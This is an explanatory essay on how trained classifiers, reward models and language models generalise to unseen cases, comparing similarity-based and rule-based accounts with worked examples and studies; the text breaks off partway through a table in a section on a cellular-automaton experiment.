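# How learned classifiers and reward models apply generalisations to new cases without explicit rules

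## How a trained system reaches a verdict on a case it has never seen

A classifier assigns an input to one of several categories, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A reward model scores a response, usually text that a chatbot has produced in answer to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot further. Both learn from examples that people have already judged, but they are useful only because they can also give verdicts on inputs that nobody has judged, which is called generalisation. To measure how well a system generalises, developers test it on held-out cases, which are judged examples kept out of training.

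Programmers can also write the rule themselves. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a rule that classifies a text as positive if it contains the word "love" without "don't" before it. Anybody can read such a rule, but it breaks easily. It would classify "I would love to have those two hours back" as positive. Features of a text interact, data change over time, and people find it hard to write rules that hold up across many situations. So developers usually collect labelled examples and let a fitting procedure find the pattern. The procedure produces a set of numbers, and it is not obvious in what sense they amount to a rule.

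### One review through a classifier

Logistic regression is one of the simplest learned classifiers. It works on a short list of numbers, each measuring a feature, which is a property of the input that the system responds to. Suppose a film-review classifier counts words of praise ("great", "enjoyable"), words of blame ("awful"), and pronouns such as "I" and "you". Each feature has a weight, a number set in training that determines how far the feature pushes the verdict and in which direction. In an example by Jurafsky and Martin, the weights are 2.5, −5.0 and 0.5, and the program adds a constant of 0.1 at the end.

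A new review comes in with two words of praise, one of blame and two pronouns:

score = (2.5 × 2) + (−5.0 × 1) + (0.5 × 2) + 0.1 = 1.1

The score can be any number, so the program passes it through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps it to a number between 0 and 1. Here σ(1.1) is about 0.75, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the verdict is "favourable". The textbook's version uses six features, and its output is 0.70 for a review in which the reviewer calls a film "hokey" and "second-rate" but then admits to having enjoyed it.

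The program contains no explicit rule for judging reviews. Its instructions are to multiply, add, squeeze and compare with 0.5, and with other features and weights the same instructions would sort spam. The weights give the verdicts a definite but sometimes odd pattern. For example, a review with three words of praise and two of blame comes out unfavourable if it contains four pronouns (0.40) and favourable if it contains five (0.52). Nobody decided that a fifth pronoun should change the verdict or wrote that into the program.

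With three features, a person could still work out the learned pattern afterwards and write it as an inequality, but this soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. A neural network is roughly many logistic regressions stacked in layers, where each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and training sets the features as well as the weights. The network turns an input into a list of numbers, called its representation of that input, and no programmer chose what each number should measure. The last step may still compare a weighted sum with a threshold, but the numbers being added no longer correspond to named features.

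### Scores instead of categories

Most reward models are language models with a different last step. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and replace the part that predicts the next word with a weighted sum that turns the final representation into one number. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the model takes a prompt and a response and produces a score in one pass through the network. We write r(A) for the score of response A.

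The examples that people supply are usually comparisons. A judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and never has to say that an answer deserves 7.3. To get from scores to choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that also serves to rate sports teams from their results:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69 per cent chance that a judge would pick A. Equal scores give 50 per cent. Because the formula uses only the gap, scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69 per cent, and a score on its own does not mean "good" or "bad".

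Training adjusts the weights to make the choices people made in the recorded comparisons more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the penalty for each pair in the form −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the judge in the example picked A, the penalty is about 0.37. If the judge picked B, it is about 1.17, and training changes the weights more, to lower A's score and raise B's. The same change also alters the scores of many responses that no judge has compared, because all scores are computed from the same weights. Nobody specifies these scores directly; they result from fitting the recorded comparisons.

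The formula rests on assumptions that often fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are never circular, a single number captures them, only differences between scores matter, and it doesn't matter which judge compared the responses. The data have problems too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reasonable judges disagree and that a judge may reward a confident answer that is wrong. A reward model can therefore fit its comparisons well even when it is unclear which property of the responses drives its scores.

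### Why past verdicts leave the next one open

Even perfect data would not determine how to classify a new case. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) illustrate this in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* with a buyer choosing mangoes at a market. The buyer has already tasted some mangoes and rated the colour and softness of each on a scale from 0 to 1. Each mango is then a point in a square, and a classifier is any way of marking off part of the square as "good". Any number of regions include all the good mangoes tasted so far and exclude all the bad ones, but only some of those regions include the mango on the stall today.

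Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, put a figure on this. Take the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and suppose that an unknown function assigns one of the same nineteen numbers to each. Three observations are in: 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8, and 11 goes to 11. Where does 0 go? The natural guess is 0, on the theory that every number goes to itself. But consider the function

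x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

with arithmetic that wraps round at 19 the way a clock wraps round at 12. The added product vanishes at 4, 8 and 11, so this function fits all three observations too, and it sends 0 to 9. Altogether 19¹⁶ functions fit, about 288 quintillion, and they divide evenly over the open case: exactly 19¹⁵ of them for each of the nineteen possible answers.

Now imagine a learner that starts out treating every function as equally likely. After the three observations it still gives each answer for 0 a chance of one in nineteen. It has stored three facts and has no better idea about a fourth. Anything that beats chance on new cases must therefore come to the data already tilted towards some functions and away from others. This tilt is the learner's inductive bias. (The word carries no suggestion of prejudice, and it has nothing to do with the constant of 0.1 in the film classifier,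 which textbooks unhelpfully call a "bias term".)

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience cannot supply the tilt, because relying on whatever has worked before assumes that it will work again. That assumption is itself a guess about unseen cases, so the same counting applies to it. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution in which each creature has one function wired into it and dies on any day when the function gives the wrong output. If the original creatures were a uniform sample of all possible functions, those that survive the tests on 4, 8 and 11 do no better than chance on the fourth day, because selection has only removed the creatures that failed the earlier tests.

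The counting treats every function as equally likely. The world seems not to be like that, because otherwise trained systems would not work as well as they do. The result is therefore compatible with their success, but it shows that the data alone did not produce it.

In a neural network, the bias towards some functions over others has at least two sources, both of which Sterkenburg and colleagues describe. The architecture fixes which functions the network can express, and the training procedure selects one of the many weight settings that fit the examples equally well. According to much recent work, the result is a bias towards simple functions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that this bias gets stronger as networks grow, because simple solutions occupy a larger share of the possible weight settings. That would help to explain why very large networks, which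 could fit almost any data, still generalise.

How much the bias towards simple functions explains is disputed. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) observes that it helps only where the process behind the data is itself simple. Classical learning theory has a theorem that connects a simple *class* of classifiers with similar performance on old and new cases, but Sterkenburg and colleagues find no such theorem for the simplicity of an individual classifier. They suspect that the word "simple" is being used in place of an argument. Their narrow objection seems sound: networks may well favour simple functions, but it still needs to be shown why this would improve performance on new cases.

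### Conforming to a rule and following one

If the weights and the tilt together fix the verdict on a new case, whether the system has a rule depends on what "having a rule" means. The English rule that "an" goes before a vowel sound and "a" before any other sound illustrates several possible meanings. In a grammar book, it is a stated rule. A Danish pupil who learned it from the book, writes "an hour" because of it and corrects "a hour" as a slip is following the rule. A tourist who reads "an apple" and "a beer" off a phrase card only conforms to it, because he produces the right words without understanding when to use each article. A native speaker who never heard the rule still says "an" before a newly invented word that starts with a vowel sound. Presumably something in her responds to vowel sounds and produces the "an". If so, the rule is implicit in her. It is not written anywhere in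 her, but it describes the structure that causes what she says.

The philosopher W. V. Quine thought the native speaker's case much less clear than the others. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), he imagined Danish schoolboys learning English, some from one grammar and some from another that allows exactly the same sentences. The boys end up sounding alike, and both grammars "fit" the speech of all of them, but each "guides" only the boys who studied it, and neither guides native speakers. Quine was arguing against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers unconsciously have one particular grammar in mind. Quine replied that if two grammars allow the same sentences, checking which sentences a speaker accepts cannot show which one the speaker has in mind. He left open whether other evidence could show it, and asked what that evidence would be.

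Trained systems present much the same difficulty. As with the nineteen numbers, a classifier's verdicts on any finite test fit a great many rules at once, so a good test score cannot establish that a particular one is implicit in the network. The obvious place to look for that evidence is inside the network, which researchers can inspect and alter far more freely than a speaker's brain.

Following a rule requires both the right inner cause and a standard by which a deviation counts as a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the usual example: for someone continuing 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 by the rule "add 2", writing 12 is correct and writing 13 is incorrect. If the film classifier labels the review with five pronouns "favourable" when the reviewer hated the film, the label is a mistake by the standard of the people who labelled the examples.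 The program still did the sum correctly, so judged by its weights it made no mistake. It is far from clear that a trained system has any standard of its own that it could fail to meet.

Psychologists use "rule-based" in a different sense, which doesn't require a stated rule. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) adopts their contrast between rule-based decisions, which use the fewest features that separate the categories, and exemplar-based decisions, which use overall similarity to known examples. The difference is one of degree and depends on how many features affect the decision. A network that sorts objects by colour and ignores their shape counts as rule-based in this sense, even if nobody stated a rule and no deviation would count as an error. A lender's printed scorecard that adds up thirty facts about an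 applicant does not, although it is a stated rule.

There are four competing accounts of how a trained system decides a new case. On the similarity account, the system in effect compares the case with those it learned from and gives it the verdict of the ones it most resembles. On the acquired-rule account, training builds a structure inside the network that computes a rule, and the system applies this rule to the new case much as a calculator adds new numbers. Defenders of the judgement account argue that no rule can determine its own application, so applying a concept to a case takes a capacity that further rules cannot supply. They disagree about whether a machine could have this capacity. On the sceptical account, there is no fact about which rule the system applies. This doubt goes back to Saul Kripke's argument that nothing in a person's past use of "plus" shows that the word meant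 addition rather than a function that gives different answers for sums not yet done.

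## The view that new cases are decided by similarity to learned ones

A person bitten by a German Shepherd may grow nervous around other large dogs but stay relaxed with the neighbour's chihuahua. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) uses this example in reviewing how people and animals extend what they have learned. The bite may have merged with other memories into a general belief about large dogs. Or the person may have only separate memories of particular dogs, and a new dog brings back the ones it resembles. In that case, the person has no general belief about large dogs and generalises when they meet a new one.

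Psychologists call the remembered cases exemplars. On this view, training leaves a system with a store of judged cases in some form, and the system judges a new input by comparing it with them. This would be a simple explanation of how a system can generalise when nobody has stated a rule. It would also explain why a system can learn categories that nobody can define, and why exceptions cause little trouble, since each exception is another stored case that affects only the cases near it.

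### From resemblance to a verdict

The best-known exact version is the generalized context model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s. The similarity between a new case and a stored one shrinks as the distance between them grows:

similarity = exp(−c × distance)

The positive number c sets how fast it shrinks, and identical cases have a similarity of 1. The model then adds up the similarities for each category:

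P(category) = summed similarity to that category's exemplars ÷ summed similarity to all exemplars

Suppose a learner is sorting coloured shapes into two invented categories, "dax" and "fep". Let c be 1 and the distance be the number of features that differ. The learner has seen a green diamond (dax) and a purple diamond (fep), and now sees a green circle. The circle differs from the green diamond only in shape, so their similarity is e⁻¹, or 0.368. It differs from the purple diamond in both features, so their similarity is e⁻², or 0.135. The chance of "dax" is 0.368 ÷ (0.368 + 0.135), about 0.73.

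Suppose a third example is added, a purple circle labelled "fep". All three examples fit the rule that green things are daxes and purple things are feps, so a learner using that rule would not change its answer. But the purple circle has the same shape as the new case, which adds 0.368 to the fep side. The chance of "dax" falls to 0.368 ÷ 0.871, about 0.42, so the similarity-based answer changes to "fep". Part of the fall comes from having two feps and only one dax. Counting the green diamond twice to balance them gives 0.59, which is still well below 0.73.

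### Networks as kernel machines

Machine learning has its own version of this idea, the kernel machine. As *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains, it compares a new input x with every training input by means of a kernel, K, a function that returns a number for how similar two inputs are:

score(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

Each coefficient a sets how much one training example counts and in which direction. The constant b is a starting value.

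A model can be a kernel machine without looking like one. Suppose a film-review classifier counts only words of praise and words of blame, and trains on a favourable review with counts (3, 1) and an unfavourable one with counts (1, 2). Training starts from weights of zero, adds the favourable counts and subtracts the unfavourable ones, which gives weights of (2, −1). A new review with counts (2, 1) then scores 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. We can get the same score without the weights by measuring the new review's similarity to each old one, multiplying matching counts and adding the products. The similarity is 7 for the favourable review and 4 for the unfavourable one, and 7 − 4 = 3. The two methods always agree because they are the same sum done in a different order. It is therefore equally exact to say that the classifier applies a rule about praise and blame or that it compares new reviews with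 remembered ones.

For networks with many layers, the connection comes from how they train. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly nudges the weights in whatever direction reduces the error on the training examples, and a nudge that changes the output for one input also changes it for others. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, captured this spillover in a kernel:

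K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how sensitive the output for x is to each weight. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if changing the weights moves both outputs together. Jacot and colleagues proved that a network's outputs change according to this kernel throughout training, even for inputs outside the training set. The kernel generally changes during training, and stays fixed only in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where the measure of similarity is set before training begins.

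In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) added up the tangent kernel over training and showed that a network of any width has the kernel form, provided the training steps are small enough. He concluded that a network's weights are in effect its training examples laid on top of one another, and that the network compares a new input with all of them at once. He also doubted that deep networks discover new representations.

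This is the strongest form of the similarity view, but a remark in the same paper weakens it. The coefficients in the theorem depend on the new input, whereas those in an ordinary kernel machine are fixed before it arrives. This makes the formula closer to a record of how much each training example contributed to the output. Such a record exists for any network trained this way, including one that had learned an exact procedure for addition, so the theorem cannot show that a particular network relies on similarity instead of a rule.

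It is easier to test whether real networks behave like machines with a *fixed* kernel. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) compares an image network trained to tell dogs from horses with its tangent kernels. Error fell as a power of the number of training images, with an exponent of 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinitely wide kernel and 0.185 for the kernel of the untrained network. Ten times as much data therefore roughly halved the network's error, but divided the kernels' errors by only about 1.6 and 1.5. The network's kernel also kept improving through most of training. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) had earlier reported that ordinary image networks beat their infinitely wide counterparts by 5 to 6 per cent.

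According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), the most widely discussed fault of tangent-kernel theory is that it omits feature learning. If real networks do compare new cases with learned ones, they seem to learn their measure of similarity during training.

### Testing networks on daxes and feps

In 2022, Dasgupta and colleagues adapted the dax and fep puzzle to test trained systems. A system learns from one of three sets of examples and then classifies a green circle.

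| Condition | Daxes in training | Feps in training | What the green circle tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond | purple circle | whether colour or shape is easier to learn |
| Zero shot | green diamond | purple diamond | whether the system copes with a new shape |
| Partial exposure | green diamond | purple diamond, purple circle | whether shape sways a verdict that colour could settle |

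The exemplar-versus-rule measure is the accuracy after zero-shot training minus the accuracy after partial exposure. A system that uses only colour scores zero, because the purple circle does not affect its accuracy. The more the purple circle lowers accuracy, the more exemplar-based the system is. On artificial data, a plain logistic regression scored zero and a kernel method scored high. Small neural networks scored in between, and widening them raised their scores.

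The researchers then tried film reviews, with sentiment in place of colour and the presence of the word "film" in place of shape. A network that had never seen "film" in training classified reviews containing it with 84 per cent accuracy. Another network had seen the word, but only in reviews of the opposite sentiment, and its accuracy was 30.1 per cent. That is worse than guessing, so a comparison that weighs both features equally can't fully explain it. The 19.7 per cent accuracy in the cue-conflict condition suggests that the network learned "film" much more easily than sentiment and relied on it.

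Blond men are scarce in a widely used collection of celebrity photographs, and networks classify them badly. When networks were trained to tell men from women, removing all the blond women from the training data raised accuracy on blond men from about 60 to 75 per cent. When they were trained to recognise blond hair, removing the men who weren't blond raised it from about 50 to 68 per cent. The removed photographs were correctly labelled, yet including them had lowered accuracy on blond men, as the exemplar formula would predict.

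The drop also depends on which combinations the training data contain, so it can't be explained by the simpler idea that the networks had picked up a misleading correlation alone, for instance between being blond and being a woman. When Dasgupta and colleagues used a different mix of photographs that had the same correlation but included some examples of every combination, even the one they tested, the drop disappeared.

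Still, "exemplar-based" here means only that a system uses more features than it needs. In one of the paper's own checks, the researchers gave a logistic regression an extra input, the product of the two features, and it scored as clearly exemplar-based even though it stores only a few weights and no examples. Taylor and colleagues make the same point about people. Someone who generalises successfully may be consulting a summary formed earlier or comparing separate memories on the spot, and observers cannot tell which from the behaviour alone.

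### Examples in the weights and examples in the prompt

Language models are a more complicated case because they can learn from examples in two ways. Training on examples changes the model's weights. A user can also put labelled examples in the prompt, and the model can use them without any change to its weights. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial-exposure test both ways on small transformers, the kind of network that language models use.

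When the transformers learned the examples in training, they were completely rule-based, using only the one feature that mattered. When the examples came in the prompt, the same kind of network split its answers about evenly between the two labels, as an exemplar learner would. The training result is the opposite of what Dasgupta and colleagues had found for film reviews and faces. This experiment used a different architecture and artificial lists of numbers, built so that neither feature was easier to learn. Either difference could explain the disagreement, but no single answer holds for all neural networks.

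Chan and colleagues found that a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) partly used rules to generalise from examples in its prompt, while a model with one billion relied almost entirely on similarity to those examples. Training a small transformer on tasks that required a rule also made it generalise from its prompt by rules. They suspect that ordinary language has the same effect because it is full of rule-like structure, provided the model is large enough to learn it.

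Since then, two studies from 2025 have found more signs of rules. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave language models an experiment designed for people. The learner sees sets of objects, labelled to show which are "wudsy", and has to work out what the word means. In some versions an object is wudsy if it is the only medium-sized one in its set, so the same blue triangle can be wudsy in one set and not in the next. Resemblance between individual objects doesn't help the learner find this rule. The models matched people's learning at least as well as the best existing theory, which builds hypotheses from logical parts and had far outperformed similarity-based accounts. The rules the models seemed to infer were not quite the ones this theory predicts, so the models may be using something less tidy than textbook logic.

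Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used a game in which the player sees a few numbers and judges which others belong with them. After seeing 10 and 3, people tend to accept nearby numbers, with less confidence the further away they are. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, showed little of this decline and mostly followed mathematical rules. Bazigaran and Sohn fitted a statistical model with a setting for how much a player favours rules over ranges of nearby numbers. The best-fitting value was 0.9 for people and 1, the maximum, for o1-mini. But after a single example, o1-mini accepted hardly anything except the number it had been shown, so it was not applying a rule in that case. Three other language models gave less orderly answers, and all four are now well behind the state of the art.

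The strongest evidence for this view comes from word endings. English turns "available" into "availability" but "selfish" into "selfishness", and adjectives ending in "-ive" or "-ous" can take either ending. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) tested which ending GPT-J, a language model whose training text is public, would give to invented adjectives. They then fitted two simpler models to the words in that text, one that extracts rules and an exemplar model, the generalized context model, which compares new words with stored ones. For regular endings, both matched GPT-J's choices equally often, so those cases cannot show whether GPT-J relies on rules or similarity. For "-ous", the exemplar model matched GPT-J 70 per cent of the time and the best rule model 66 per cent. For "-ive", they matched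 it 69 and 66 per cent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

For the invented word "pepulative", the rule model predicted "pepulativity", because "-ity" is the usual ending after "-tive". GPT-J predicted "pepulativeness", and so did the exemplar model when it counted every occurrence of each word. This is probably because "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times.

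GPT-J was also more confident about words it had met often, even in the most regular classes. If it built "selfishness" by rule each time, the word's frequency shouldn't matter. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles none of these classes by rule. That seems too strong, because a network could combine a rule with memory and show the same frequency effect. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that GPT-J relies on a rule alone. This may not be surprising, because *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that people also depart from rules in a great many cases.

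*LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) suggests that memory still matters in larger models. Mun and colleagues tested how models extend facts such as "airplanes are fast". In about half of cases, the largest models rated "fast" no more likely after a mention of strong engines than after "airplanes" alone. The smallest model rated it more likely 82 per cent of the time. Larger models also more reliably rated the bare statement at least about as likely as one with an irrelevant detail, such as "red airplanes are fast". Mun and colleagues count that as successful generalisation, but a model that rated "fast" much less likely after "red airplanes" would also pass. They suspect that larger models memorise the bare statement more strongly.

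### Similar in what respect?

A green circle resembles a green diamond in colour and a purple circle in shape. The exemplar formula cannot classify the green circle until each feature has a weight. The worked example used equal weights for colour and shape, but this was an assumption.

The generalized context model allows for this by giving features different weights. If a difference in colour counts as 2 and a difference in shape as 0, the green circle is at distance 0 from the green diamond and at distance 2 from both purple objects. The chance of "dax" is then 0.79, whatever the circle's shape. The model still compares the new case with stored ones, but its classifications now follow the colour rule. If the weights were learned, then colour was already established as the relevant feature before the comparison. Someone who thinks that networks acquire rules would say that learning the weights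 was learning the rule, and that the comparison only applies it.

*Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2021) reports a harder case for the similarity view. The experiment trained networks to copy five-digit binary numbers. All the training numbers were even, so they ended in 0, and all the test numbers were odd, so they ended in 1. A learner that compares raw digits can't produce the right answers, because every answer it has stored ends in 0 and no blend of them can end in 1. An ordinary network copied 12 per cent of the odd numbers correctly. A convolutional network copied 100 per cent correctly, because it uses the same weights at every position and so applied what it had learned about a 1 in one position to all the others.

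A defender of the exemplar view can say that the last digit of the new number is similar to a 1 elsewhere in a training number, because the network ignores position. But it does so because its designers chose an architecture that ignores position, and "copy each digit" describes what such a network does at least as well as "find a similar digit".

Exemplar theorists can fairly reply that every account needs a representation, including the rule account, since a system that cannot detect colour cannot apply a rule about colour. The dispute is over how the system gets from its representation to a verdict, and there may be no short rule for that step. Many categories consist of a few common types and many unusual cases, which the system may have to remember one by one.

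### Why rare cases may have to be memorised

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) turned this reply into a mathematical argument. The argument starts from the observation that image classifiers often fit their training data almost perfectly, including odd and mislabelled pictures, even though, according to textbooks, this should harm their performance on new ones. Feldman counts a label as memorised if a system trained on all the data gets it right but would probably get it wrong if trained without that example.

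Suppose a collection of 50,000 photographs includes only one of an unusual kind of bird, and nothing in the other photographs would help a system label it. If about one in 50,000 future photographs will show that kind of bird, memorising the label is worthwhile because the system will then label those photographs correctly too. If the kind is so rare that it will never come up again, memorising the label does not help. One photograph is not enough to tell which is true, so a system has to memorise the labels of both sorts of bird to get the recurring ones right.

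Failing to fit rare examples matters more when there are many rare kinds. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples are then the only ones of their kind. A system that does not fit them has an error rate on new cases about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible system, which would be about 15 per cent with ten categories. The argument assumes that learning the label of one example helps a system label others of the same kind. Feldman points out that methods based on the nearest stored example work this way, and thinks deep networks probably do too.

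Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the data, and compared networks that had seen a given photograph with networks that had not. They found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training photograph markedly affected how the networks classified a particular test photograph. The pairs involved 1,462 test photographs, and for 1,298 of these only one training photograph had such an effect. In most pairs the two photographs visibly resemble each other.

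The similarity account looks right for those photographs, but they make up only 2.92 per cent of the test set. The evidence for them comes from removing examples, which makes it stronger than a match between verdicts and a formula. No single memorised photograph had so large an effect on the rest of the test set, and this fits the joint influence of many exemplars and a general pattern equally well. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that later work on language supports Feldman's theory, but finds it unclear how far the theoretical case for memorising extends to more typical data.

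Memorised examples can also be useful in a way that resemblance does not explain. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add the digits shown in three handwritten images. Some training images instead showed unfamiliar characters, each of which appeared exactly once. A network that processed the three images separately before combining them could handle a new input containing two of these characters, as long as it had memorised its training data. Networks that had not memorised the data, or that could not combine what they had learned about separate images, did much worse. Similarity to a stored image may well explain how the successful network recognised each character, but it does not explain how the network found the sum, because it had never seen those two characters together.

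## The view that networks acquire rules nobody stated

A network that can add two characters it has never seen together seems to have learned how to add. On the acquired-rule account, networks that generalise well have learned rules, such as the rule for addition. But anyone who inspects a network finds only weights, so defenders of this account have to explain what it would take for a network to have one rule and not another.

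A network's verdicts alone can't show whether it has acquired a rule. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network whose verdicts on pictures of cats and dogs fit both a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. Testing it on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted, catlike pupils would rule out one of them, but the other would still describe only the verdicts, not what in the network produces them.

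### Three conditions for having an unwritten rule

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a standard for what he called tacit knowledge of a rule. A system must do more than conform to the rule, but it need not store the rule in a database, as older AI programs did. Budding explains Davies's three conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

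Davies's first condition, *semantic description*, is that the inputs and outputs stand for something. The input "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" is about a tower, and the output "Paris" names a city. Systems that handle text meet this condition easily. It matters because what the inputs stand for determines which of them belong together. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" shares few words with the first input, but both concern the same fact.

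*Syntactic structure*, which here is unrelated to grammar, means that inputs which belong together share some physical property inside the network, and that this property determines how the network processes them. For example, one unit might be active whenever a sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower and at no other time.

The main condition for tacit knowledge is *causal systematicity*. The network must use the same component to answer all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower. A network could instead memorise each sentence separately and produce "Paris" by a different route each time. The two networks would give identical answers to the sentences they trained on, but only the first would have tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

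This suggests an answer to Quine's question about what evidence could show which grammar guides a speaker. Researchers can alter the component and see what else changes. In the first network, one alteration should change the answers to all sentences about the Eiffel Tower, while the network still places the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin. In the memorising network, the alteration should change only one answer. Philosophers disagree about whether "knowledge" is the right word for such a structure, since a network may have no beliefs or concepts. Budding leaves that dispute aside, and the dispute doesn't affect whether a rule is implicit in a network.

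### Why Davies thought networks would fail

Davies himself denied that neural networks could meet the condition of syntactic structure. A network usually represents a word by a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. The word "coffee" produces different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", and the two patterns may share no property. In that case nothing ensures that both phrases reach the same component, so causal systematicity fails as well.

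Budding replies that Davies's requirement is too strict. Language models turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. The two patterns for "coffee" are close but not identical, and she argues that this is enough for both to go through the same processing.

This may well be right, but it makes the acquired-rule account less distinct from its rival. Closeness is a kind of similarity, so if closeness determines which component handles a new sentence, the network applies a rule only after something like a comparison has selected it. Closeness is also a matter of degree, so an oddly worded sentence about the Eiffel Tower might be too far away to reach the right component. Only experiments on real networks can show whether this happens.

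Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts in the language model GPT-J. They first disrupted the activity inside the model until it gave wrong answers, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the right answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then changed the weights there so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit also changed most of its answers to paraphrases of that claim while leaving most of its answers about other things unchanged, as causal systematicity predicts.

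Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases, and others affected unrelated facts. When Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023, they found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so the method may not have identified where the model stores the fact.

A later, more damaging result comes from *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine recent editing methods on two language models. In one example, the edit was supposed to change the mother language of Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited models completed both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". It made little difference whether the sentence used for the edit contained "is" or "is not". All nine methods failed on negated sentences in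 all four collections of facts tested, and all did much worse when the model had to label the new fact true or false.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the edits merely tie a name to an answer and bypass the words in between. Such an edit would carry over to many paraphrases, so success with paraphrases is weak evidence that anyone has found and changed a stored fact. But their result concerns what the editors put into the models. What the models learned in training could be better organised, and Budding could still be right about it.

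### A truth table with one line missing

"The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is barely a rule, because it covers a single fact in many wordings. A better test would use a rule that covers different cases, and include a case the network would get wrong if it relied on similarity to known ones. Gray (2026) built such a test in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, using a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1 and change in steps. A cell's next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. In the automaton called Rule 150, the cell becomes 1 if an odd number of these three values are 1s, and 0 otherwise. Whether a number is odd or even is called its parity.

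Three cells can form eight patterns, so the whole rule fits in a table with eight lines. Gray trained small transformers to predict how rows of 101 cells develop, but did not score their output wherever one particular pattern occurred, at any step.

Suppose the missing pattern is 111, for which the right answer is 1. Parity changes whenever a single cell changes, so the three patterns nearest to 111 all have the answer 0. The exemplar formula, which adds up a new case's similarity to stored ones, gives these figures with c = 1:

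| Visible patterns | Cells that differ from 111 | Answer | Similarity of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 101, 011 | 1 | 0 | 0.368 | 1.104 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 2 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.406 |
| 000 | 3 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The chance of the right answer is 0.406 ÷ 1.560, or 0.26. Tossing a coin would do better.

With the coloured shapes, we could help the formula by giving one feature more weight than another. That doesn't work here. Let p, q and r be the similarity that remains when only the first, second or third cell differs. The total for the right answer minus the total for the wrong one is then

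(1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r) − 1,

which is below zero for any weights. If the formula ignores the first cell, for instance, 011 counts as identical to 111 and has the opposite answer. Gray proves related results for kernel methods whose similarity shrinks with distance, for nearest-neighbour votes and for decision trees. In the experiments, methods of these kinds scored 0 per cent on the missing line.

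A defender of the similarity account could reply that networks learn their own measure of similarity, but Gray shows that the first stage of this network cannot supply a helpful one. For a cell in a given position, the learned embeddings can shift and stretch the eight patterns, but 111 stays nearest to the same three. When Gray applied a nearest-neighbour method to the representations after the second layer, it got between 72 and 100 per cent of the missing cases right in networks that had succeeded. So in these networks 111 did come to resemble the patterns with the same answer, but this was because the networks had already computed the parity. The resemblance therefore can't explain how they computed it.

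### How later mistakes give the answer away

If training ignores every output for 111, it may seem impossible for a network to learn the right one. The explanation is that the network predicts four steps in a row and uses its own output at each step as the input for the next. Here is a short stretch of cells, with zeros on both sides:

| | Network gives 1 for 111 (right) | Network gives 0 for 111 (wrong) |
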